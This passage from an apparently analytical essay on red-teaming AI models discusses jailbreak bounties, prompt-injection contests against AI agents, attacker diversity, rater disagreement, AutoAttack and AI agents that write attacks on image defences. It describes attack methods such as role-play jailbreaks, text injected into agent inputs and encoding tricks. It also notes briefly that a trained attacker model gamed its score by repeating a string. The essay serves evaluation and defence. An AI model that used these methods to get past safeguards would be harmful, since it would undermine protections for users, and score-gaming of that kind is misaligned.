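Dividing by the number of queries adjusts for some versions receiving more attacks, but it can't remove the effect of chance when there are so few successes. If the final version had been no better than the oldest one, attackers would have found about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The results favour the newer versions, but one more high-risk attack found against the final version would have doubled its rate.

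The hours per discovery are more informative about how to organise a test. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest version took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' own estimates, and the one against the next version took 100. The only high-risk attack on the final version took 30 of the roughly 1,736 hours that attackers spent on that version. Even thousands of people with 50 minutes each would be unlikely to find attacks like these.

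The two-stage version shows most clearly that attackers are not interchangeable. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort. More participants like those in the bounty might eventually have found one too, though we can't tell from the bounty figures how many it would have taken.

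### Falling returns for each bug hunter

Paying strangers to find faults has a longer history in ordinary software. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website where companies offer rewards for bugs, to learn how the number of bugs found depended on the number of people looking, and how one person's prospects changed with each discovery.

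The number of bugs found in a programme grew in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of bug hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters found about 2.14 times as many bugs. An individual hunter's chance of making a k-th discovery within one programme fell in proportion to k^−1.85, so a tenth discovery was only 28% as likely as a fifth.

Rewards rose for later discoveries, but not fast enough to offset the falling chance of making them. The expected payoff from a hunter's kth discovery fell in proportion to k^−0.45, or by about 27% each time k doubled. For hunters who moved between programmes, the chance of another discovery fell much more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/k, and the expected payoff rose slightly.

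Maillart and colleagues explain this by differences in skill and outlook. Each hunter tests the software in ways that others may not think of, finds the bugs those methods can expose, and then has much less to contribute. The researchers advise companies to put more effort into recruiting new hunters than into keeping successful ones.

In the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, successes kept coming at a steady rate, and 50 people supplied most of them. This is compatible with falling returns in new weaknesses, because the contest also counted repeated uses of the same method. The models stayed the same, and a participant could use one good method dozens of times. A bug bounty, by contrast, normally pays only for the first report of each bug, and the company then fixes it, so the hunter has to find another.

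The exponent of 1.10 is weaker evidence for recruiting than it looks. It comes from comparing programmes, and a large company with a lot of software may have both more bugs and more hunters. The data also consisted of rewards, so the hunter count seems to include only people who found at least one bug. If so, the link between hunters and bugs is partly automatic, because every hunter counted adds at least one bug. If 1,000 recruits joined and 950 found nothing, only the other 50 would appear in the figures.

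### How many weaknesses remain?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they count species. After catching a few hundred butterflies, they want to know how many species they haven't seen. The usual starting point is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If N is the number of butterflies caught and f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about

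f₁ / N

If many species have been seen only once, many more are probably still unseen. The computer scientist Marcel Böhme has applied this reasoning to automated software testing, treating test inputs as butterflies and the behaviours or bugs they reveal as species.

Suppose an evaluator sorts 200 successful attacks into 40 kinds of weakness, of which 20 appeared once and eight appeared twice. The chance that the next successful attack will reveal a new kind is about 20/200, or 10%. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen kinds. It is f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice, which here gives 400/16 = 25. By this estimate, at least 25 kinds remain undiscovered beyond the 40 already found, though together they would account for only about 10% of successful attacks. That might reassure a company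 whose attackers choose methods much as the testers did. It would not help against an attacker who assumes the company has probably fixed the common weaknesses and searches specifically for rare ones.

The estimate assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same source. Contest attacks often violate this assumption, as the five families found by Dziemian and colleagues show. The families contain 117 attacks and none has only one member, so counting every attack gives an estimated chance of 0/117 that the next one belongs to a new family. If each person counts only once per family, there are 13 observations and four of the families have a single contributor, so the estimate becomes 4/13, or 31%.

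Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the contest, because there were only 13 observations and a family had to cover at least three scenarios to be included, which guaranteed the zero. But the comparison shows how much one person can lower the estimate by repeating a successful method. An evaluator who wants to know what new attackers would find should count people rather than attacks, because one person's repeated attacks are weak evidence of what the next person will try.

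The result also depends on how attacks are categorized. If two attacks with different wording exploit the same weakness, counting them as separate kinds increases the number of kinds seen only once and makes the system look less thoroughly explored. Broad categories have the opposite effect. Experts usually agree on which species a butterfly belongs to, but there is no settled list of the ways a language model can fail.

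The system and the attackers also have to stay much the same. A software update can remove old weaknesses and introduce new ones, and the earlier counts then no longer apply. If no participant has the skill to find a certain weakness, it will not appear in the data, however many attempts they make. An estimate from the bounty on Anthropic's two-stage classifiers could have covered only what that group of attackers was likely to find, not the universal jailbreaks that outside experts later discovered.

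## Which differences between attackers matter?

Fifty attackers who all use the same technique will all fail if the system resists it, and adding fifty more like them won't help. The evaluator needs someone who uses a different technique. But only some differences between attackers affect which failures a group finds.

### Method, expertise, culture and background

Attackers with different methods search in different ways. Repeated queries, for example, can find errors that gradient masking hides from a gradient attack.

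Expertise affects both what attackers try and whether they recognise a success. A chemist can tell whether a chatbot's answer about a poison is correct, but most people can't. In Anthropic's study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), some paid participants asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, and the researchers didn't know whether these people could judge the answers. The researchers also saw no attempts to get harmful computer code among the 38,961 attacks, although the models' training data included code. They suggest that a group with more specialists might have tried it.

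Attackers with different languages and cultures can expose failures that never come up in English. A Thai speaker can check whether a chatbot that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Thai, and may notice an insult that looks harmless in translation. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out that most red teaming is in English, which leaves out many groups of people.

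Social background includes gender, ethnicity, age and disability. Someone who has often been the target of a stereotype may know versions of it that others have never heard.

These differences overlap, but attackers who differ in one way may not differ in another. Two people from different continents may send nearly identical messages if they learned jailbreaking from the same online guide, and two sisters with the same education may attack in quite different ways.

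### Fifty people with one method or two

Suppose a defence has an even chance of being immune to method A and, independently, an even chance of being immune to method B. If it isn't immune to a method, each user of that method has a 5% chance of breaking it. With 50 users of A, the chance of at least one success is

½ × (1 − 0.95^50) ≈ 46%

If 25 people use method A and 25 use method B, each group has about a 36% chance of succeeding, so the chance that at least one group succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.36)^2, or about 59%. A crowd that only uses A can't have more than a 50% chance, however large it is, because the defence is immune to A half the time, but a crowd that uses both methods can approach 75%.

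The table extends the example to other crowd sizes and to five independent methods, with people divided equally among them.

| People | One method | Two methods | Five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 21% | 22% |
| 50 | 46% | 59% | 67% |
| 500 | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Variety among attackers matters a great deal with 500 people but hardly at all with ten, when the main risk is that none of them is good enough. Going from 50 users of A to 500 adds only about 4 points, while splitting the 500 between A and B adds another 25.

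A large crowd can also benefit from a worse method. Suppose only 1% of B's users can break a defence that isn't immune to B. With 50 people, splitting them equally between the two methods lowers the chance of success from 46% to 43%, because it takes 25 people away from the better method. With 500 people, the same split raises the chance from 50% to 73%.

These gains depend on resistance to A being independent of resistance to B. If every defence that resists A also resists B, adding B can't raise the 50% limit. Two gradient attacks with slightly different settings are probably close to this case. If every defence resists exactly one of the two methods, a large enough crowd that uses both will almost certainly succeed. An evaluator rarely knows in advance which case applies, but can check afterwards whether the people who used B broke any defences that the users of A had not.

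### Can a varied group beat a group of the best?

Hong and Page (2004) argue in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that ten people picked at random can do better than the ten with the best individual records. Their paper is about problem solving in general, but an evaluator with only ten places for attackers faces the same choice.

They simulated simple programs, called agents, that look for high values on a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three different step lengths between 1 and 12. An agent with steps 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then does the same with steps of four and eleven, and repeats this until no step leads to a higher value. In a group, each agent starts where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops only at a point where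 every member is stuck.

Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 possible agents by their individual results, then compared the ten best with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the ten best averaged 92.56 as a group and the random ten averaged 94.53. The best agents tended to have similar steps, so they often got stuck in the same places. The random agents were also only slightly weaker individually, since the best of all the agents scored 87.3 on its own in one typical run and the worst scored 84.3.

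The paper also proves that a group drawn at random from a pool of candidates will do better than an equally large group of the pool's top performers, if the group and the pool are large enough. The proof assumes that no agent ever moves to a worse solution, that no agent always finds the best one, that at least one agent can improve on any solution except the best, and that one agent is better on average than any other.

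#### Thompson's criticism

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial and has no bearing on hiring. She explains the proof using a die and six different agents, of which agent 1 is the best. The random group is formed by rolling the die 50 times, with each roll adding a copy of the agent with that number. This group almost certainly contains all six agents, which together always find the best solution under the theorem's assumptions. The other group consists of the 50 best agents drawn in 10,000 rolls. These are almost certainly 50 copies of agent 1, which together do no better than one copy and so sometimes fail.

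The random group wins because its rival consists of identical copies. An employer or the organiser of a red-teaming contest therefore can't use the theorem to choose among people who are all different. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as originally stated, but holds if we also assume that no two solutions have equal value.

She also repeated Hong and Page's simulation and got the same result. But when she built groups to be as diverse as possible by the paper's measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the random groups did well because they were random, not because they were diverse.

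Other researchers dispute parts of Thompson's criticism. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), Kuehn considers her mathematical objections incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds her point about randomness valuable. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer defends diversity as the explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues also reject the randomness explanation, because some kinds of diverse group regularly beat random ones.

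#### When skill carries over

Grim and colleagues found a more serious limit to the result. When they repeated the simulation with groups of nine, the random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 circles, but the best agents on each circle were mostly lucky. Because the values were random, an agent's success on one circle didn't predict its success on another. For example, all nine of the best agents on one circle had the steps 4 and 12, but none of the best agents on the next two circles had either.

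Grim and colleagues then gave neighbouring points similar values, so an agent that did well on one circle tended to do well on similar ones. On these smoother circles, groups of experts typically beat the more diverse groups.

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, explain why the random groups did so well in the original simulation. Each agent has three of the twelve possible steps, so the chance that all ten members of a random group lack a particular step is 0.75^10, or about 6%. In nearly half the cases, the members of the random group had all twelve steps between them and could try every step. When Reijula and Kuorikoski added a regular rising pattern for skilled agents to follow, the groups of top performers generally won. Random groups had a slight advantage only when the groups were large and following the pattern took many different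 steps.

Skill in attacking AI systems probably carries over from one task to another, judging by the contest teams that did well in both attack and defence. This is a reason not to pick ten attackers at random.

Choosing the ten highest scorers could also be a mistake. Suppose three candidates have each attacked ten practice targets. Ana broke targets 1 to 8, Ben broke 1 to 7 and Chi broke only 9 and 10. Ana and Ben, the two highest scorers, broke eight different targets between them, but Ana and Chi broke all ten. Hong and Page similarly argue that a person's value to a group depends on who else is in it, and that an ideal group would be both able and diverse. To choose such a group, an organiser needs to know which targets each candidate broke as well as how many.

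The simulation also assumes that agents build on one another's progress. Competing attackers have little reason to share a half-finished attack, so diversity may help them less than it would help a team.

### SIKE and borrowed mathematics

The history of the encryption scheme SIKE shows how much a new method can matter after years of expert scrutiny. In 2017, teams of cryptographers entered SIKE and dozens of other schemes in a NIST competition for encryption that quantum computers could not break. SIKE's security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret chain of maps between two elliptic curves, which are mathematical objects common in cryptography. Researchers had proposed this approach in 2011, and nobody had found a practical attack on SIKE by July 2022, when NIST advanced it to the fourth round.

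Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack on SIKE. For the smallest version in the competition, it recovered a secret key in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE required each side to reveal where its secret maps sent certain points. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a 1997 theorem by the mathematician Ernst Kani about surfaces made from pairs of elliptic curves. The theorem allowed them to test guesses about the secret chain one step at a time instead of guessing the whole chain at once.

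In the worked example, a crowd with only one method stops making progress at 50%, and the years of failed attacks on SIKE may have been similar. However, Castryck and Decru already worked on this kind of cryptography and had published research that used related surfaces. Kani's theorem came from outside cryptography, but it took specialists to see how to use it. A mathematician who knew the theorem but had never studied SIKE would have had no reason to try it.

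This is a single, famous case, so we can't tell from it how often methods from other fields succeed where familiar ones have failed. But it does show that someone from the same profession, and even the same department, can bring a method the others lacked.

### Differences in skill and expertise

Ganguli and colleagues had 324 people in the United States attack randomly assigned language models in open-ended conversations. As in the later contests, a small minority made most of the attacks. The researchers estimated each person's skill from how harmful the models' answers were, and found that some people were much better than average and others much worse.

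These figures can't show whether background made any difference. Only 115 of the 324 people completed a survey about themselves. Of these, 94 were white, ten were Black and three were Asian. The researchers collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't link people's backgrounds to the kinds of attacks they tried or how well those attacks worked.

Many attacks on many subjects can still use only a few methods. Some workers reused one sentence pattern and changed a couple of words each time, and the researchers point out that workers could earn more by finishing tasks quickly. In their own tests, Anthropic staff succeeded with a type of attack that was missing from the whole collection, which was to ask the model to play a malicious character. Role play needs no technical training, so the staff differed from the workers in method and perhaps in familiarity with the models. Because the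 staff tests were informal, we can't compare how much effort each group spent on each discovery.

A talented attacker can also come from outside computing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the company's original public platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan launched that platform in September 2024, when most targets were chatbots. A lawyer may be good at finding loopholes in written rules, but this is one person in a community that grew to about 15,000, and the top performer's profession could be a coincidence. To learn whether lawyers are unusually good at attacking chatbots, we would need to know how many other lawyers tried and how well they did.

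The necessary skills have also changed. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on AI agents now take considerably more technical expertise to set up, and that fewer people are able and willing to attack the leading models. He also said that a non-technical undergraduate could probably become fairly competent without years of experience. Fredrikson wants people to join his platform, so he has a reason to be optimistic about newcomers, but less reason to exaggerate the shortage of skilled attackers. If he is right about both, organisers who want variety may increasingly have to train people as well as invite them.

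### Testing in other languages and regions

Singapore's government and Humane Intelligence held a red-teaming challenge in late 2024 in which people from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural bias in English and regional languages.

A challenge of this kind can find failures that an English-only test would miss. It is harder to tell whether the attackers' culture made the difference, because the language changed too. A model might produce more stereotypes in Vietnamese because it had less safety training in that language, and an outsider with a translation program might then find many of the same failures. To separate the two effects, an organiser could have local attackers and outsiders with translators work on the same targets for the same amount of time, then have the same local judges rate all the results.

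In July 2026, Microsoft presented a programme with a similar purpose, the External Red Team Alliance, which works with universities, researchers and regional experts to identify new risks (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). Universities may contribute new methods and regional experts local knowledge, so Microsoft could learn more by recording each group's findings separately. If it reported only the total number of failures, outsiders couldn't tell whether the regional experts had found failures that a larger group of university researchers would have missed.

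### Are people better at attacking on behalf of their own group?

Weidinger and colleagues at Google directly tested one kind of social difference using STAR, a method they developed. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's language models and tried to make it break a rule. A program generated separate instructions for each conversation. These could specify the rule, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group of people to get the model to attack. Participants chose their own topics.

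For these two rules, members of the targeted group made half of the attacks and outsiders made the rest. Weidinger and colleagues expected that group members might know the stereotypes about their own group better and so produce more realistic attacks, but they found no significant difference in success between the two.

This is the best evidence here on whether attackers' social background matters, but a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a small difference. The detailed instructions may also have reduced the difference, because outsiders learned from them whom to target and what kind of failure to look for. And the test compared how often attacks succeeded, not which failures they found. If members and outsiders each succeeded 40% of the time but exposed different stereotypes, a mixed group would expose more stereotypes than either group alone.

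The instructions strongly affected which subjects people covered. Weidinger and colleagues compared their STAR conversations with samples from Ganguli and colleagues' Anthropic collection and the 2023 DEF CON challenge, using a program to sort the conversations into 20 clusters by topic. Conversations about gender or racial bias, especially towards women, made up about 25% of the STAR sample but only 4% of the Anthropic sample and 1% of the DEF CON one. An organiser who wants attacks on a neglected subject may therefore be able to get them by asking, without recruiting different people.

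Even so, participants in all three efforts largely missed some problems that ordinary users had run into. The comparison also included 3,165 real conversations that users of a Google system had flagged for undesired behaviour. About 30% of these fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with less than 1% of the 11,626 red-teaming conversations. Another 13% fell into a cluster about images and software, compared with 0.1%. Some of this gap is because of the rules, since STAR participants, for example, could not upload files. Users may also flag an answer for being useless rather than dangerous. But people trying to make a model misbehave seem to think of different things from people simply trying to use it, and that difference may matter more than many differences among attackers.

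### More failures, or a different idea of failure?

If a more diverse group reports more failures, its members may have found attacks that others missed, or they may have counted as failures some answers that others would have accepted. STAR found a difference between raters, the people who judged whether the model had broken a rule, but not between attackers.

Raters who belonged to the group under attack judged that the model had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases. The paper reports the rate for outsiders as 30% in its text and 39% in a table, but 39% is more plausible because their rate was 41% for each of the two rules separately. The difference between the two kinds of rater was statistically significant for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Only 17% of these conversations had raters of both kinds, so the comparison is mostly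 between judgements of different conversations.

Members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references to the group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when a user made a prejudiced remark and the model failed to challenge it. They also seemed more likely to accept an answer because it contained a refusal or a disclaimer. A panel of only outsiders would therefore miss some kinds of failure and report more of others.

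An evaluator can easily mistake more sensitive raters for better attackers. Suppose people from groups P and Q each produce 100 conversations with a model. Raters from P find 45 failures in each set, and raters from Q find 39 in each. If each group rates only its own conversations, P's attackers appear to cause 45 failures and Q's only 39, although the two groups attack equally well. Having both groups rate both sets would reveal the mistake.

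Raters can disagree a lot even when nobody has selected them for their differences. Ganguli and colleagues asked three reviewers to rate 1,000 of the attacks on a five-point scale, then compared the reviewers' ratings with each other and with the attacker's own. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the full scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Leaving out the attacker's own rating raised the second figure to 0.55. They call this poor to fair agreement on what counts as a successful attack.

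Some of these disagreements come from unclear rules. In STAR, raters differed on whether a fictional story containing a harmful stereotype broke the rule, and on whether the model was to blame if the attacker had tricked it. A developer can settle these questions with a more precise rule. Other disagreements arise because a remark that insults some people goes unnoticed by others, and a clearer rule won't make everyone notice it. If three of ten raters recognise an insult, a majority vote records no failure.

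STAR had two raters explain their judgements in writing. If their ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, an arbitrator read both explanations and gave a third judgement, and the researchers kept all three. When an attack targeted a particular group, they normally chose raters and arbitrators from that group, arguing that the people affected have the best claim to decide what offends them. Matching raters to groups made recruitment harder. The researchers couldn't find enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so they had fewer conversations about those groups.

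The choice of raters matters much less when a program can check the result. Anyone could verify that Castryck and Decru had recovered a SIKE key, and an organiser can check a log to see whether an email agent sent a file to a stranger. In those tests, the organiser can spend the whole recruiting budget on attackers with different methods. In tests for hate speech or cultural bias, some of the budget has to go to raters, and the organiser should report each group's ratings separately so that readers can see how much the failure rate depends on who judged.

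## Can automated attackers replace a crowd of people?

A program can attack every new system in the same way, and usually costs much less than a contest. Programs have long been better than people at attacking image classifiers, but in 2025 groups of people were still finding attacks on language models that a good program missed.

### Why images were easier to automate

In most of computer security, according to Nasr and colleagues, people invent the attacks and use programs as tools. The exceptions are simple searches, such as guessing passwords. Attacking an image classifier turned out to be close to a simple search. Because each pixel can be made slightly lighter or darker, a program can use the gradient to work out how to adjust every pixel at once. It can also check on its own whether the change is within the limit ε and whether the classifier's label is now wrong. People were needed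 mainly to adapt the code when a defence disrupted the gradient.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tried to automate more of the attacker's work by combining four attacks into one program, AutoAttack. It has no settings to tune, so the result doesn't depend on the user's skill.

Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD, the method of repeated gradient steps described earlier. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which weakens the attack if it is poorly chosen. The new versions start with large steps, halve them when progress slows, and continue from the best point found so far.

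The two versions differ in what they try to change. One uses the usual loss, which can fail if the classifier is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives three labels scores of 10, 8 and 4, then converts these into probabilities. If its designer multiplies every score by 100, its answers stay the same, but the probability of the second label falls from about 12% to about 10^−87. A computer typically rounds this to zero. The gradient then becomes zero as well, and the attack has nothing to follow. The other version uses a ratio, which in its basic form is

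(correct label's score − best wrong label's score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

In the example, the ratio is 2/6 before the multiplication and 200/600 after it, so the trick has no effect. The attack tries to push the ratio below zero, which happens when a wrong label has the highest score.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using the classifier's scores but not its gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

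The table gives robust accuracy for four of the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10. The fourth is Mądry and colleagues' network.

| Classifier | No attack | PGD, usual loss | PGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
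| 4 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

Using different attacks helped in two ways. Some attacks failed badly on a classifier that another attack could break. On the first classifier, PGD with the usual loss hardly reduced accuracy, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. On the second, FAB found no errors. Attacks of similar strength could also succeed on different images, as on the third classifier, where the combination reduced accuracy more than any single attack did. On the fourth, the combination was almost no better than the best single attack.

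No component was best in every case. Square Attack was usually the weakest on colour photographs, but it was at least as effective as any other component on all nine classifiers of handwritten digits.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers that make no random choices. In 48 cases it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. In the remaining case it came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had needed much more computation. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences rather than a final one.

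### The RobustBench leaderboard

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) based *RobustBench*, a public ranking of image classifiers, on AutoAttack. Because a standard attack doesn't suit every defence, the ranking generally excludes classifiers that make random choices, give no usable gradient or run an optimisation for each input. They argue that such defences often obstruct gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

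AutoAttack calculates new changes for each classifier, so in that sense it moves second. But its methods are public and fixed, so a defender can design a classifier to resist them. Croce and colleagues therefore also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attack, when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Under the same limit, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of the network of Mądry and colleagues to 44.0% and that of an ordinary network to 0%.

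Progress on the leaderboard has slowed or stopped since 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, none published after 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same model first.

The model in second place shows why adaptive attacks matter. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a component to an already robust network and claimed a record 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack. An adapted attack, which estimated gradients through the new component, reduced this to 73.10%. Bunzel, who used only AutoAttack scores, still called the model the most robust.

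The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. According to RobustBench, an adapted attack reduced the MeanSparse model's accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, which put it behind a model with 42.66%. A newer attack had reduced that model's accuracy by only 0.01 points more than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack therefore seems nearly as strong as the best known attack on some adversarially trained networks, but it can miss a weakness in an unfamiliar component.

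### More than 500 people against one search program

Words are harder to adjust than pixels because a word can't change by a small fraction, and a slightly different wording can alter a model's answer unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues describe one gradient attack that makes 512 queries in each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to choose 20 tokens (words or parts of words). They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and say that skilled people routinely do better than automated attacks.

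They also organised a contest with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an AI agent to read while it carried out a user's task in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace described earlier. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions and then try again, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest one in each challenge also won $200.

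Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, though most submissions failed. With the MELON defence on a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% without it. The detailed results list a success rate of 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence, perhaps because of rounding or because success there also required the agent to finish the user's task.

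The success rate per submission is a poor measure of these defences. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 9.3% without PromptGuard, a filter for suspicious text, and 23.8% with it. The filter is unlikely to have made the attack easier. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or participants may have resubmitted a text that had already worked.

Nasr and colleagues compared people with their automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in about 20 of them (69%).

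Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the program, and the other two people did worse than the program. The program was therefore roughly as effective as a strong individual, and the crowd's larger lead came from combining many people's results.

#### Was the effort comparable?

The crowd had many more chances than the program, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario while the program had one run of at most 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues note that the fastest participant needed as few as 50 queries, but this figure excludes the queries of everyone who failed. A fair comparison of cost would include those queries, the participants' time, the prizes, and the cost of developing and running the program.

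Other differences favoured the program. Against detectors, it received a confidence score after each attempt. Participants had to let the agent complete the user's task, although the comparison counted only whether the attacker's goal was met. They also had a reason to spend time shortening attacks that already worked instead of trying another scenario. Some may have used scripts to submit attacks repeatedly, so the human results may include automated attempts.

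Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would improve the search a lot, because its results vary widely. The size of the improvement depends on how the 69% success rate was distributed across scenarios. If the search had a 69% chance in every scenario, two independent runs would break about 90% of scenarios and five would break 99.7%. If it always succeeded in 20 scenarios and could never succeed in the other nine, more runs would leave the figure at 69%. We can't distinguish these cases from a single run per scenario.

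Extending a single run may help less. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, well before its limit of 800.

### Do a thousand runs count as a thousand attackers?

Running a program a thousand times is like using a thousand attackers who have all learned the same method. As with the single-method crowd in the previous section, repetition helps only with weaknesses that the program has some chance of finding.

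In the AutoAttack results, the first run of FAB found no errors in the second classifier, so more runs would probably have achieved little. One run of Square Attack fooled that classifier on about three-quarters of the images it had originally labelled correctly.

Programmers can build some variety into a single program. The search used by Nasr and colleagues stores its best attacks in a grid, sorted by length and by how much they differ from one another. Each cell keeps only one attack, so a single successful approach can't fill the collection. A language model then writes new attacks based on some of the stored ones. Without specific guidance, it tried several strategies, including encoding the text in different ways. But every run used the same language model, so some ideas may never have appeared.

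An evaluator can test how much the runs differ by sorting their successful attacks by the kind of weakness each one exploits. If the hundredth run still finds new kinds, it adds something like a new attacker. If later runs only repeat earlier findings while people or another program find new kinds, the evaluator should count the runs as closer to one attacker. This is similar to counting people instead of attacks in the Good–Turing estimate.

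Another option is to run several different attack programs, but someone has to create them. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles its own combination of attacks. It draws on the attacks already in AutoAttack, so it automates combining attacks but not inventing them.

### Can AI agents write their own attacks?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work of the experts who had broken image defences. An agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images, and had to write a program that altered the images within a set limit. The agent succeeded if the defence's accuracy on the altered images fell below half its original level.

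The benchmark had 51 implementations of defences from real research projects. Another 24 came from a course on robustness evaluation, whose creators had rewritten published defences to make them easy to analyse.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that followed the steps a human expert would take. It got the defence running, made the defence's gradient usable, tried an attack with one gradient step, and then tried one with many.

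With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this agent broke 11 of the 51 real implementations and 13 of the 24 course versions. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke more of the course versions (18) but fewer of the real ones (the paper gives both six and nine). Success on tidy course exercises was therefore a poor predictor of success on research code.

Many attempts failed before the attack itself began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real implementations into a usable form and obtained usable gradients for 22. None of the tested models broke any of the 16 implementations that relied on an outdated software library. Giving a model the paper describing an earlier successful attack didn't help much, which suggests that programming was a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas.

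These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones are much better at programming, so the scores are out of date. The cost was already low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence depending on the model. If newer agents can get most research code working, a defence's inventors could afford to have an attack written specifically for it before they publish.

Automated attackers still need a reliable definition of success. When Nasr and colleagues trained a model to attack one defence, the model learned to repeat a string many times, which earned a high score but revealed nothing useful about the defence. They checked the attacks by hand to exclude such cases. In the contest, people also had to settle appeals when the automatic judge made a mistake.

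### Training attackers on contest data

A contest can supply examples for training an automated attacker. Gray Swan AI, the company behind two of the large contests described earlier, has an attacker of this kind called Shade. Such a program could apply methods from hundreds of people to a new system in an afternoon and combine methods known to different participants. It would also miss the methods that the crowd missed, unless it found them through its own search.

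An evaluator could test whether the program can go further by training it on earlier contests and then having it attack the systems from a later one. Its training data would have to exclude the later participants' methods. The program and those participants would need the same access and a similar budget, and the evaluator would compare the kinds of weakness each found.

In Google DeepMind's 2026 tests, described earlier, cooperating AI agents found attacks that simply reusing a public contest's results would have missed. But the agents could adapt to the models being tested, whereas people had written the contest attacks beforehand. The tests therefore don't show whether the agents would beat people attacking the same models.

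People and programs can also work together, as when outside experts used automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers. An organiser with a limited budget could run the available programs first, then pay people only for kinds of attack the programs missed. The organiser could then add those attacks to the programs, use them to test the next system for the same weaknesses, and spend the next round of prizes on finding other weaknesses.

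## How far can the numbers from a contest be trusted and compared?

An organiser deciding where to spend the next round of prizes, or a buyer deciding which model is safer, needs a number that summarises the contest's records. In the contest of Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people attacked AI agents based on 13 models, and the results yielded several such numbers. The table compares the most and least robust models.

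| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% | 8.5% | 17 |
| Attempts that caused the harmful action, hidden from the user or not | about 2% | about 16% | about 8 |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 35% (13 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) | 2.8 |
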